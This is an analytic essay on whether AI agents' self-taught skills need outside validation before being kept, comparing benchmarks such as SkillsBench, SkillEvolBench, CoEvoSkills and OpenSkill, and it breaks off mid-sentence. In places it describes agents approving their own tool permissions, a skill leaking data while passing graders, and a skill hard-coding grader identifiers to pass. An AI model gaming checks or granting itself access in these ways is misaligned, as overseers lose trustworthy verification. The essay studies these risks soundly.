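# Must an AI agent's self-taught skills be validated from outside before they are kept?

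## What a self-taught skill is and what it means to commit one

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a code interpreter. It works on a task over many steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. By default, an agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that has already carried out a routine correctly has to work it out again, because the only record of it is in a transcript that the system throws away. Pasting every known procedure into the model's input uses tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) on every task, and retraining the model is too slow for procedures that change whenever a company changes its software.

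A *skill* is a reusable procedure, in code, written instructions or both, that an agent can load in a later task. A *skill library* stores these procedures between tasks. People write many skills by hand, but a self-taught skill is one the agent drafts from its own experience. Someone or something then has to decide whether the draft is good enough to keep, and it is not obvious that the agent that wrote it can decide alone.

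### The learning loop

Suppose a company's finance team has an agent that cleans spreadsheets. In April the London office sends an export of expense claims. The file has subtotals among the data rows, a few repeated lines, and dates stored as text, such as 03/04/2026.

1. The agent does the task. It deletes the subtotals, drops the repeated lines and converts the dates, reading the day first as the British do.
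2. The system records the *trajectory*, meaning what the agent did and observed during the task.
3. From the trajectory the agent proposes a *candidate*, a new or revised skill that is not yet in the library. Here it is a script called `clean_expense_export`, with a few lines on when to use it.
4. A *gate*, which is whatever check decides the matter, accepts or rejects the candidate.
5. If the gate accepts, the system *commits* the candidate: it puts the skill into the library so that future tasks will use it.
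6. In May another export arrives, this time from Chicago. The agent finds the skill by its description, loads it and runs it.

In Chicago 03/04/2026 means 4 March. The script turns it into 3 April and reports no error.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds this loop for the video game Minecraft. The language model GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it and runs the program in the game. It uses the game's feedback and any error messages in its next attempt. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic, judging from the player's state whether the program has achieved the task. If the critic approves, the system adds the program to the skill library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

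Badhe and colleagues put the last steps of the loop into a formula:

$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}_t \cup \{s^*\}, \qquad s^* = \arg\max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{C}}[R(s,x)] \quad \text{subject to } V(s^*)=1$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the library at time $t$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the range of situations in which the skill applies, $R(s,x)$ is the reward for using skill $s$ in situation $x$, and $V$ is the gate, which outputs 1 or 0. The average reward over all of $\mathcal{C}$ is what matters, but nobody can compute it when the decision is made, because the agent has seen only one file from one office. $V$ has to stand in for that average. The formula doesn't specify who writes $V$.

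### What form a skill takes

The survey *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies (an expense export has arrived), a procedure, a condition for stopping (no subtotals remain, or the script has failed), and an interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as opening a file. A plan serves only one task, and a memory of an episode records what happened rather than how to act. Whether something is a tool or a skill depends more on its history than on its content. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) points out that the same Python function is a tool when someone else supplies it and a skill when the agent proposes, revises and maintains it.

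The form of a skill largely determines how it can be checked. Voyager's skills are code functions with names like `craftStoneShovel()`, so they can be tested by running them. Other systems save short lessons in plain language, such as "find out which office sent the file before reading the dates". These can't be executed, so they can only be judged indirectly, by how later tasks turn out.

Many recent systems combine the two in a SKILL.md folder, a format Anthropic introduced publicly in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). The folder holds a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Under the Agent Skills *Specification*, an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, at roughly 100 tokens each. It reads the full instructions only after picking the skill for a task, and it opens the scripts and other files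 as needed. The format's official validator checks the file's header and the naming rules. It would reject `clean_expense_export` because names may contain hyphens but not underscores. If the agent changed the underscores to hyphens and renamed the folder to match, the skill would pass even though it still had its date error.

A skill can also be a change to the model's weights. This change often takes the form of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adds to a fixed model. Such a skill has no text to read, so developers can test it only by observing the model's behaviour. It works only with compatible base models, and there is no single entry to delete if it turns out badly.

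### From Voyager to the libraries of 2026

The idea of storing procedures is older than language models. The cognitive architectures ACT-R and Soar formalised procedural memory decades ago, and reinforcement learning has had "options", multi-step actions with conditions for starting and stopping, since 1999. Voyager brought the idea to language-model agents in 2023, but little followed at first. Li's audit set of 124 papers contains 2 from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Anthropic released its folder format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, having already said it hoped agents would "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, its coding agent, Codex, automatically detects newly installed skill folders. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists public platforms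 that each hold between 40,000 and more than 700,000 skills. However, it uses the largest of these to chart the growth of human-written skills, so the totals are weak evidence of how much agents teach themselves. Self-teaching has nonetheless reached ordinary products. On its *Hermes Agent* page, Nous Research describes an agent that creates skills from experience and improves them during use.

### Why a commit matters more than an answer

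If the agent misreads the dates in one answer, one spreadsheet is wrong, and the person who asked for it has some chance of noticing. If the agent commits a skill that contains the misreading, the error can recur in every task that loads the skill. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) count an update as self-evolution only if it has a lasting effect on how the agent acts. Li writes the change from one state of the library to the next as $\mathcal{L}_t \to \mathcal{L}_{t+1}$ and treats it as a learning rule in its own right, even though the model's weights don't change.

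A committed skill also affects tasks that don't call it directly. Voyager composes complex programs from simpler ones, and a monthly report skill that calls `clean_expense_export` would similarly pass on its wrong dates. Even if no task ever calls a skill, the agent still sees its name and description at startup and has to choose between it and better skills. The agent also draws its next candidate skills from later trajectories, which it produces with the committed skill already in use. A *rollback* restores the library to its state before a commit, which removes the skill but doesn't correct the wrong dates already in the accounts.

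Systems draw the line between proposing and committing a skill in different places. Google's Gemini CLI drafts skills from past sessions, but no session loads a draft automatically. According to the *Auto Memory* page, the draft stays in the project's memory directory until the user promotes or discards it. Hermes Agent saves skills with its own tool, and Nous Research's *Skills System* page mentions an optional approval step. An agent that writes a skill file is therefore proposing a skill in Gemini CLI, but committing one in Hermes Agent if approval is off. Some research systems add stages in between. Li describes gates that tentatively admit or quarantine a candidate, then promote or demote it as evidence comes in.

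### Who sets the criterion, and can the learner alter the result?

Gao and colleagues describe learning from experience as a function that takes the current agent, a trajectory and a feedback signal $r$, and returns a changed agent. They use $r$ whether the signal comes from the environment or from inside the agent, for instance from its own confidence. The difference matters a good deal for deciding what to keep. To see it, we can ask who sets the criterion for success and whether the learner can alter the result.

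*Internal validation* is a check in which the learning agent, or another instance of the same model, writes or applies the criterion. *External validation* is a check that uses a criterion and evidence that the learning agent does not write and cannot alter. Either a person or a program can carry out external validation.

| Check | Who sets the criterion? | Can the learner alter the result? |
|---|---|---|
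| The agent's own opinion | The agent | Yes, it writes the verdict |
| Tests the agent writes | The agent | Yes, through its choice of what to test |
| Execution in an environment | The environment for crashes and errors; for success, whoever interprets the outcome | It cannot change what happened, but it may control what gets reported |
| Held-out tasks with a fixed grader | Whoever wrote the tasks and the grader | No, provided it has no access to either |
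| Human review | The reviewer | It cannot write the verdict, but it may supply the evidence |

In the spreadsheet case, the agent's opinion would be that the dates look consistent. A test written by the agent might confirm that every entry in the date column is now a real date. It would pass, because it relies on the same assumption as the script, that the day comes first. Execution shows only that the script finishes without an error, not that it read the dates correctly. *Held-out tasks* are tasks that the tester keeps apart from the ones the skill came from. Here they could be ten exports from other offices, each with a correct version that an accountant prepared earlier. One file from Chicago, where the month comes first, would expose the fault.

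Environment checks are the hardest to classify as internal or external. Li classes Voyager's gate as a unit test, as do Badhe and colleagues, which makes it sound external. But Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the critic so that they would not have to hand-code a success check for each new task. The game supplies the evidence, so GPT-4 cannot simply declare that the player is holding a shovel, but GPT-4 still judges whether the state of the game amounts to success. Under the definitions above, this is internal validation on external evidence. Human review can have the opposite defect. An accountant who reads only the agent's summary of its tests applies her own criterion to evidence that the agent wrote.

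This scale measures a check's independence, which is separate from how much the check covers. The SKILL.md validator is fully external if the agent cannot modify it, but it does not check dates. Li similarly observes that tests that execute a skill are precise but narrow, while a language model acting as judge covers more but is easier to fool or drift away from. A thorough internal check might catch faults that a thin external one misses, so we learn little from calling a check "external" until we know what it is for.

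### Does it work, is it safe, and who may approve it?

Badhe and colleagues' $V$ returns a single bit. Their examples of it range from unit tests to formal proofs, and they want it to reject faults ranging from broken syntax to a skill gaining permissions it should not have. "Validated" in the title question can likewise mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

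One question is whether the skill works beyond the case it came from, which is the question about Chicago. The evidence is how well the skill performs on new files with known answers.

Another question is whether the skill is safe. Suppose the agent found that an online converter handles the awkward dates best, and wrote that step into the script. Every output could then be correct, and a grader that compares finished spreadsheets would give full marks, even though each run sends staff names and bank details to an outside server. Evidence about safety has to come from what the skill does while it runs: which files it touches, where it sends data, which permissions it uses, and how it handles hostile input.

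The remaining question is whether someone with the authority to approve the skill has done so. The script drops repeated lines. Two identical taxi fares on the same day may be a double entry or two journeys, and whoever is responsible for the accounts has to decide whether the company deletes, flags or pays such lines. More test files would not settle this, because the correct output depends on that decision. The evidence needed is a record of who approved the rule and on what authority.

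This last question is easy to overlook in the Agent Skills format. A skill's header may include an experimental field, `allowed-tools`, that lists the tools the skill is pre-approved to use. A person who writes a skill grants that approval, but when an agent writes one, it approves its own request in any product that applies the field without a further check.

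## How agents form hypotheses and turn experience into candidate skills

An agent has to write a skill before anyone can check whether it works, is safe or has approval. Li treats collecting evidence and proposing a change to the skill library as separate stages. Mistakes at either stage determine what the gate must later catch.

### From one attempt to a draft

When the agent sorts the claims in the April export from London by date, it might find 3 April ahead of 28 March. It sees that the column contains text instead of dates and guesses that the sort compared characters from left to right. It tests the guess by converting the column to dates and sorting again. To do this, it must know which number is the day. In this file, 28/03/2026 shows that the day comes first, since there is no twenty-eighth month.

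The agent now has a working procedure, but the trajectory also contains the file's location, the exact column headings and perhaps a failed attempt to open the file. The agent has to remove the incidental details, then write down the rest with the conditions under which it applies.

Even finding the cause of a failure is harder than it looks. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted many spreadsheet tasks, and other instances of the same model analysed the trajectories. The instance that analysed failures could open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. The system dropped any failure it couldn't explain. For comparison, another version used a single model call with only the log as input.

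The researchers examined 33 failures that both versions of the analyst had diagnosed. The two strongly agreed on 4 and clearly disagreed on 18. When the log contained a parsing error, the log-only version attributed the failure to that error in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the version that could inspect the files. In one case, the log-only version listed three causes for a failure although the output was already correct. The audit was small and was done by the people who built the system, but skills based on tested diagnoses also scored higher on average in three of four comparisons, and only slightly lower in the other. The version that could inspect the files also had the correct answers to compare against, so some outside evidence was already used in drafting the skills.

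### A rule for one file becomes a rule for all

The dates in the April file put the day first, but a skill has to cover other files too, and several broader rules fit the same evidence. All expense exports might put the day first, or only London's, or only those from the accounting software London uses. The agent writes "convert the dates, reading the day first", which applies what was true of one file to every file, including Chicago's.

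Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, found real skills with the same fault. One hard-coded particular column names and an output file as though every task had them. Another originally included an instruction to create a summary file when the task required one, but a later edit changed this to always creating one. That edit raised the score on the training tasks by 5 percentage points and lowered it on new tasks by 5.

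Broad rules can be useful. An earlier edit to the same skill, which told the agent to verify that all required files existed and to check row and column counts, added only 2.5 points in training but 10 on new tasks. Counting rows makes sense for almost any table, but a compulsory summary file suits only tasks that ask for one.

Across six methods and six benchmarks, Piao and colleagues found 21 final skills that improved performance on their training tasks. Five kept the whole gain on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks, the method EvoSkill raised the training score from 42.5% to 60%, but the test score only from 27.5% to 30%. All runs used one model, and the test sets held between 17 and 40 tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. I put more weight on the overall pattern than on any one figure.

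An agent can also fail to produce a usable skill at all. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that its system created no usable skill for 28 of 75 tasks, because it needed a reusable trajectory to start from and exploration did not always find one. Some of the skills it did create relied on brittle assumptions from the original run.

### Tests that can fail

Suppose the agent tries its date rule on ten more London exports and all ten come out right. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that all expense exports put the day first, and $L$ the hypothesis that only London's do. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after a result:

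$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{result})}{P(L\mid \text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid A)}{P(\text{result}\mid L)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(L)}$$

Both hypotheses predict success on a London file, so the first fraction on the right is 1 after one file and $1^{10} = 1$ after ten. If the agent thought $A$ and $L$ equally likely before the trials, it should still think so afterwards. A single Chicago file containing 04/28/2026 would rule out $A$. The London files make it less likely that the April file was an anomaly, but they can't show how far the rule extends.

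People also have trouble testing their own hypotheses. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three ascending numbers. Someone who suspects "add two each time" might try 3, 5, 7 and hear that it fits, but it fits both rules, so the answer doesn't show which is right. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) attributes the difficulty to a "positive test strategy", in which people look for cases that agree with their hypothesis.

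*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures from Wason's study and repeats it with language models. In Wason's study, six of the 29 people got the rule right at their first announcement. On average, those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for each one that agreed with it. Among those who were wrong at first, the ratio was 0.24.

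In the language-model version, the model sees three integers and alternates between stating a guess and testing a new triple, for up to 45 turns. The 80 test games used 16 hidden rules, and each starting triple fitted at least four of them. Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. With the ordinary instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration tested more triples that fitted its guess than triples that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72.

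More reasoning did not lead to more attempts at refutation. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Prompts that psychologists had developed for people worked better. One told the model to reverse a property of the previous triple, and the other told it to track both the hidden rule and its complement. For the six configurations with extended reasoning, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without extended reasoning, the first prompt helped a little and the second slightly hurt. The prompts also made several models write more, so better test selection may not account for the whole gain.

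Wason's rule was broader than most people's first guess, so the informative triples were ones they expected to fail. The date rule is too broad, and Chicago lies inside the range it is supposed to cover. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987, and Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, that a case expected to fit a hypothesis can still refute it if the truth is narrower. The agent therefore needs a file on which it expects the skill to succeed, but one as unlike April's as it can find.

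The agent also needs a way to recognise failure, such as the accountant's corrected version or at least a reliable statement of the office's date format, because the script can misread dates without reporting an error. Some systems commit a skill only after trying and failing to refute it, but an agent can try to refute a skill while drafting it if it has suitable files.

### What agents do with the results

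Choosing a good test helps only if the agent acts on the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in a sample. They paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds, the programs that pass tool calls and results between a model and its tools. They labelled the steps in the agents' traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and looked for patterns in how the steps connected.

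In 68% of traces, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 26%, it revised a belief because of a refutation, and in 7%, it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis. The choice of scaffold explained very little of the variation in task success, so a better scaffold around the same model may not fix much.

These percentages should be treated with caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the models under study, and because a trace contains only what an agent wrote down. The result still raises a concern about self-taught skills. Agents ignored evidence most often in the workflow domains (82% of traces), where the steps are well defined and the agents performed best. Cleaning a spreadsheet is more like those domains than like chemical investigation. An agent can therefore succeed at a task without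 establishing why its method worked, and then write a skill that gives the wrong reason.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reaches a similar result by changing the data themselves. When the researchers only shuffled and renamed cells and genes, agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as when the task was rerun unchanged. When the researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that something was missing but kept their answer. They often kept it even when the evidence was reversed. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but in most runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

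One remedy is to make the agent record its beliefs and the evidence for them. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent with an ordinary planning setup went from hypotheses to tests but never wrote down a belief and then updated it against the evidence. The paper's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol requires the agent to do this and ties each change of belief to specific evidence. For the expense script, such a record would show that "day first" rests on one London file. The agent still assigns its own degrees of belief, so the record makes its judgement easier to inspect but not independent.

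### Deciding what to keep and when it applies

Comparing many trajectories can help separate the steps a task generally requires from those particular to one attempt. Ni and colleagues have the model propose an edit to the skill from each trajectory, then merge the edits, favouring those that recur. Of the 323 edits proposed in one run, 55% supported recalculating formulas after writing them and checking the results. Guidance on rare tasks, such as extracting cell colours, went into reference files that the agent opens only when it needs them.

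This relies on accidental details varying between trajectories. If the agent has forty expense exports, all from London, reading dates with the day first will be among the most consistent patterns in the collection. More experience from the same office would make the wrong rule look better supported.

Failures can help define when a skill applies. The skill-writing prompt in *SkillForge* (2026) has the model take reusable patterns from successful trajectories and use failures only to clarify when to apply them. Each skill must have an explicit trigger. Given a failed run from Chicago, the agent could keep its script but restrict it to offices that write the day first. Ni and colleagues also let failures change the procedure itself. That might work better for dates, since a script that checks the office's format could serve both cities.

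The condition for using a skill also has to be in the right place. The prompt in *SkillComposer* (2026) requires all information about when to use a skill to go in its description. An agent that reads "London files only" in the full instructions has already chosen the skill. The prompt also warns against overfitting to the current example and asks for a name as general as possible. This advice is sensible, but a model following it could delete "London" along with the file path. The model has to know which details are incidental, and one trajectory may not show this. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) likewise finds that skills can fail when agents use them in the wrong context or follow them too rigidly.

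Piao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by not keeping task-specific skills. Their method keeps only a general guide to writing skills, and the model uses it to write a new skill for each task from that task's files. Details such as column names and date formats are discarded when the task ends. On SpreadsheetBench, the method scored 60% on the test tasks, against 40% for the best existing method and 27.5% with no skill. However, it also checks its output and may retry once, which the other methods do not, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from writing new skills.

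### SkillEvolBench: does experience become a reusable skill?

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this process. An earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, had agents write skills before attempting a task, so it did not test whether they would do better after some experience. SkillEvolBench has 180 tasks in six environments: code debugging, work with web services, data processing, document conversion, research synthesis, and communication and scheduling. Each environment has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share an underlying procedure.

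Three tasks in each family are for learning. The canonical task introduces the basic procedure, the enriched task exposes something missing from that procedure, and the variant task changes the surface form. After each eligible attempt, a separate model call named the Skill Author receives a summary of the trajectory, along with feedback from a verifier, the program that grades the attempt. The feedback includes test results, checks on how the agent worked, and diagnostics. The Skill Author can then write a skill, revise one, or leave the library unchanged.

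The researchers next freeze the library, so the agent can use it but not change it, and give the agent three deployment tasks. In the context-shift task, a broader request obscures the need for the skill. The adversarial task offers a shortcut that would pass a shallow check, and the composition task requires the skill to work alongside others. The researchers also replay the learning tasks with the frozen library to distinguish improvement on familiar problems from transfer to new ones.

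Lei and colleagues ran ten model configurations in three coding-agent products (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), with models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the results with a no-skill control, in which the agent kept nothing, and a raw-trajectory control, in which it could retrieve summaries of its earlier attempts at the same task family that had not been turned into skills. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten configurations. The no-skill control had no replay, so its figure in the first column is for the original attempts at the learning tasks.

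| What the agent could use | Learning tasks | Frozen deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Summaries of its earlier attempts | 48.2% | 37.6% |

Self-written skills raised success on the tasks they came from but lowered it on new, deployment tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on the learning tasks rose from 38.9% with no skill to 48.9% on replay, while deployment success fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. Across the ten configurations, deployment success fell in eight, stayed the same in one and rose in one, by 1.1 points, or one task out of 90.

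Updating the library after every learning attempt worked better. It improved deployment performance in five configurations and hurt it in three, but the average gain was only 0.44 points. Gains also varied by task type. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using skills revised after failures, gained 6.7 points on context-shift tasks and lost 10 on adversarial ones. Each type had only 30 tasks, so a 10-point change amounts to three tasks, and the average drop across ten configurations is better evidence than any single score.

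The raw summaries did better than the skills on both measures in the table. Lei and colleagues infer that turning an episode into a skill loses details that later tasks need. Saving more did not reliably help, though, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the right details. When they required the Skill Author to add scripts, references or other resources at each revision, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.8% with no skill to 40% on deployment, but Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

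All of this happened even though the Skill Author received verifier feedback. Feedback on an attempt can be correct without showing which generalisation is right. If an accountant confirms every date in the April file, this is external evidence that the agent did the task properly. But $A$ and $L$ both predicted this result, so the agent has learned nothing about Chicago.

Ni and colleagues got a more encouraging result on held-out spreadsheet tasks. The larger of their two Qwen models solved 69.8% with the merged skill, and 56% when it instead retrieved a stored lesson from past attempts. Those lessons were already distilled, so this does not directly contradict the raw-trajectory result. The training also differed. Their system, Trace2Skill, learned from 200 spreadsheet tasks and was tested on more of the same kind, whereas the Skill Author in SkillEvolBench saw three learning tasks per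 family and then faced deliberately harder ones. When Piao and colleagues ran Trace2Skill with 40 training tasks and another model, success on new spreadsheet tasks rose from 27.5% to 37.5%, but success at fixing software bugs fell from 17.5% to 15%. More varied experience probably helps an agent find the right generalisation, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

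## When the agent is its own judge

In SkillEvolBench, a grader gave feedback on each attempt, and the skills still transferred poorly. Many agents in everyday use have no grader. The finance team that asks for a clean spreadsheet doesn't send an answer key, so the agent has to judge `clean_expense_export` for itself. It can accept its draft without checking it, or write tests and see whether the draft passes.

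### Skills kept on the agent's word

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how agents perform when nobody else checks the skills they write. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. Each task comes with curated skills, which people wrote and reviewed, and a fixed program that grades the result. In three agent products, the researchers also had the model write its own skills. One session, the creator, read the task, inspected its files and wrote skills, under instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session, the solver, then attempted the task with only those skills, which had passed no check other than the creator's own judgement.

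| Agent | No skill | Its own skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. The benchmark's first version had found a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills, and a gain of 16.2 for curated ones, according to Jiang and colleagues. Other groups have repeated an older version of the experiment, in which one session writes the skills and uses them straight away. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 1.4 points with Claude Opus 4.6, which is within the noise. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 1.6 points with the same model and a gain of 7.2 with GPT-5.2.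 The effect of an unchecked skill therefore depends a lot on the model and the set-up.

To find out why the scores fell, Li and colleagues audited a few trajectories with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills. An unread skill should barely change the score, so the audit doesn't fully explain the 11-point drops in those two products. In Claude Code, the creator and solver shared one workspace and one trial, and on one task the creator used up the trial before the solver produced anything.

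Some solvers did read the skills and got wrong answers by following them. One task asked for the mass of a scanned object. The creator wrote, as a "critical gotcha", that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and it supplied a script to convert them. Both solver runs used the script without question and reported a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill warned against that assumption. A later version of the grader also accepted the millimetre reading, so the task was arguably ambiguous. Much as in the date problem, though, the creator had turned an open question into a firm rule, and the solver had no reason to doubt it.

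The clearest success was no more reassuring, because the skill contained the answers for one particular app. The task was to repair a web app, and the creator listed that app's faulty components and the identifiers the grader would look for. The skill passed where the curated one failed.

These results cover only skills written before any attempt at the task. The benchmark's maintainers also rejected tasks on which curated skills made no measurable difference, which makes curated skills look more effective. The curated and self-written skills had different authors as well as different checks, so the table can't show how many of the self-written skills a good check would have rejected.

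### CoEvoSkills: tests from a separate session

An agent that writes tests for its own draft may build the draft's assumptions into them, as the spreadsheet agent did with its date test. CoEvoSkills tries to avoid the problem with a *surrogate verifier*, a separate model call that writes tests for a candidate without seeing the real tests. The system works like this:

1. A generator reads the task, some background documents and a general guide to writing skills. It writes a skill consisting of instructions and code.
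2. The generator runs the skill on the task and produces output files.
3. The surrogate verifier, a separate session of the same model, reads the task, the inputs and the outputs. It can't see the skill's code or the generator's reasoning. It writes a set of tests that each pass or fail.
4. If any test fails, the verifier reports which one, suggests a cause and proposes a fix. The generator revises the skill and tries again, up to 15 times, while the tests stay the same.
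5. If every test passes, the system runs the skill again in a clean environment and grades the output with the benchmark's hidden tests, which Zhang and colleagues call the oracle. A perfect score ends the process. Otherwise the generator learns only that it failed, the verifier writes harder tests, and the loop resumes, for up to five oracle rounds.

If $\mathcal{V} = \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}$ is the verifier's set of tests and $y$ the output, the surrogate score is the share of tests that pass:

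$$\tilde{R}(y,\mathcal{V}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e_k(y)]$$

Let $R$ be the oracle's score. The verifier writes harder tests exactly when something passes the model's tests ($\tilde{R}=1$) but fails the real ones ($R<1$). The system could not detect this mismatch without $R$.

On 85 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% with no skill, 53.5% with the curated skills and 71.1% with skills from this process. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can write better skills than people. But the comparison favours the agent. The system could try its skills against a task's hidden tests up to five times before the researchers scored them on that same task. If no version was perfect, it kept the one with the highest oracle score. The people who wrote the curated skills had to write for a class of problems and got no such feedback on individual tasks.

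Zhang and colleagues also removed the surrogate verifier, which supplies the model's own tests, and kept the oracle. The pass rate fell from 71.1% to 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% for an agent that read the background documents and had no skill. So up to five rounds of pass-or-fail results from the oracle added nothing to reading the documents, at least in these single runs. A generator given only "fail" has to guess what to change, whereas the verifier points to a fault. The full system also allowed many more revisions, so better diagnosis may not account for all 30 points.

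The ablations do not include the opposite case, a surrogate verifier with no oracle, so they do not show what the model's tests achieve alone. The closest comparison uses Anthropic's skill-creator, a tool that has the model draft, test and revise a skill. Zhang and colleagues had the model do this for at least three rounds without an oracle, and the pass rate was 3.5 points higher than with no skill. Yan and colleagues measured gains of 9.2 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.2 points with GPT-5.2, but they ran the tool with a newer model, Opus 4.7. Testing its own work seems to help an agent somewhat, but much less than the full CoEvoSkills process does.

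One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows what the oracle contributes. The task was to find how long a planet takes to orbit its star, to five decimal places of a day, from small dips in the star's brightness. The skill failed all 15 of the verifier's first tests, and the generator repaired the faults they revealed. The skill then passed all 15, but the oracle rejected the result because the period was not precise enough. The verifier had calculated the period itself and accepted anything within 1% of that figure. It wrote more tests, the skill passed all 20, and the oracle rejected it again.

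With a further set of tests, the verifier made the opposite mistake and marked a better answer as a failure. The generator had switched to a more accurate method and got 3.24156 days, while the verifier's cruder method gave 3.24158. The skill eventually passed everything, but if the surrogate verifier had decided which version to keep, the system would have saved the imprecise one several steps earlier.

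### How much the hidden tests decide

CoEvoSkills is therefore only partly internal. The model writes the tests that guide repairs, but an external check determines when to stop and which version to keep. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, reSolve, with a similar but more explicit division of work. reSolve starts with four candidate skills for a task. A fresh agent tries each one in a clean copy of the workspace. A "blind" verifier, which has no access to the hidden tests or the reference answer, writes checks for each candidate and scores it. If no candidate passes the hidden grader, the system keeps the two with the best scores and refines them, using descriptions of the checks they failed. It evaluates at most twelve candidates.

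The blind verifier writes new checks for every candidate, so two candidates with the same score may have faced different checks. Liu and colleagues therefore use the score to rank candidates roughly, not to estimate whether a skill is right, and only the hidden grader determines success.

Used in this modest way, the model's checks helped. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 86 SkillsBench tasks, the full system scored 74.9%. Without the ranking it scored 66.0%, a loss of 8.9 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). Liu and colleagues ran each version of the search only once, so the interval covers variation between tasks but not between repeated searches. Starting from a good skill mattered more. The full system could read the curated skill for each task and improve on it. When the researchers removed access to the curated skills, the score fell to 44.0%, still well above the 30.6% for no skill.

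The 74.9% is also partly due to outside selection at the end. For each task, Liu and colleagues kept either the evolved skill or the curated one, whichever did better in the final trials. With the curated skills, 148 of 258 trials earned a full pass. The evolved skills alone raised that to 169, and selecting the better skill for each task raised it to 188. So about half of the improvement in full passes came from knowing, after the fact, which skill had worked, and an agent on its own in a finance department would not know that.

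Yan and colleagues' system, OpenSkill, doesn't use hidden tests until the final evaluation, so it is the best place to see how well a model's own tests screen skills.

| System | Role of the model's own tests | Role of the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CoEvoSkills | Guide repairs and decide when to consult the oracle | Decide when to stop and which version to keep |
| reSolve | Guide repairs and choose which candidates to refine | Decide when to stop, then choose between the evolved and curated skills |
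| OpenSkill | Guide repairs and decide when to stop | None before the final evaluation |

### OpenSkill: what the agent's own tests let through

OpenSkill starts with a task and access to the web. It searches for information to put in a skill, and separately for facts to check the skill against, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or a published example with its answer. Queries leave out the benchmark's name so that the search can't find the answers. A verifier session then writes tests from the task and these facts, and the generator gets up to three attempts to repair the skill.

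With Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench, the resulting skills raised the pass rate from 25.5% to 43.6%, close to the 44.5% it reached with human-written skills. The same model scored 30.6% without skills in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

Yan and colleagues compared the verifier's verdict with the hidden tests on 84 tasks. They give percentages, which correspond to these counts:

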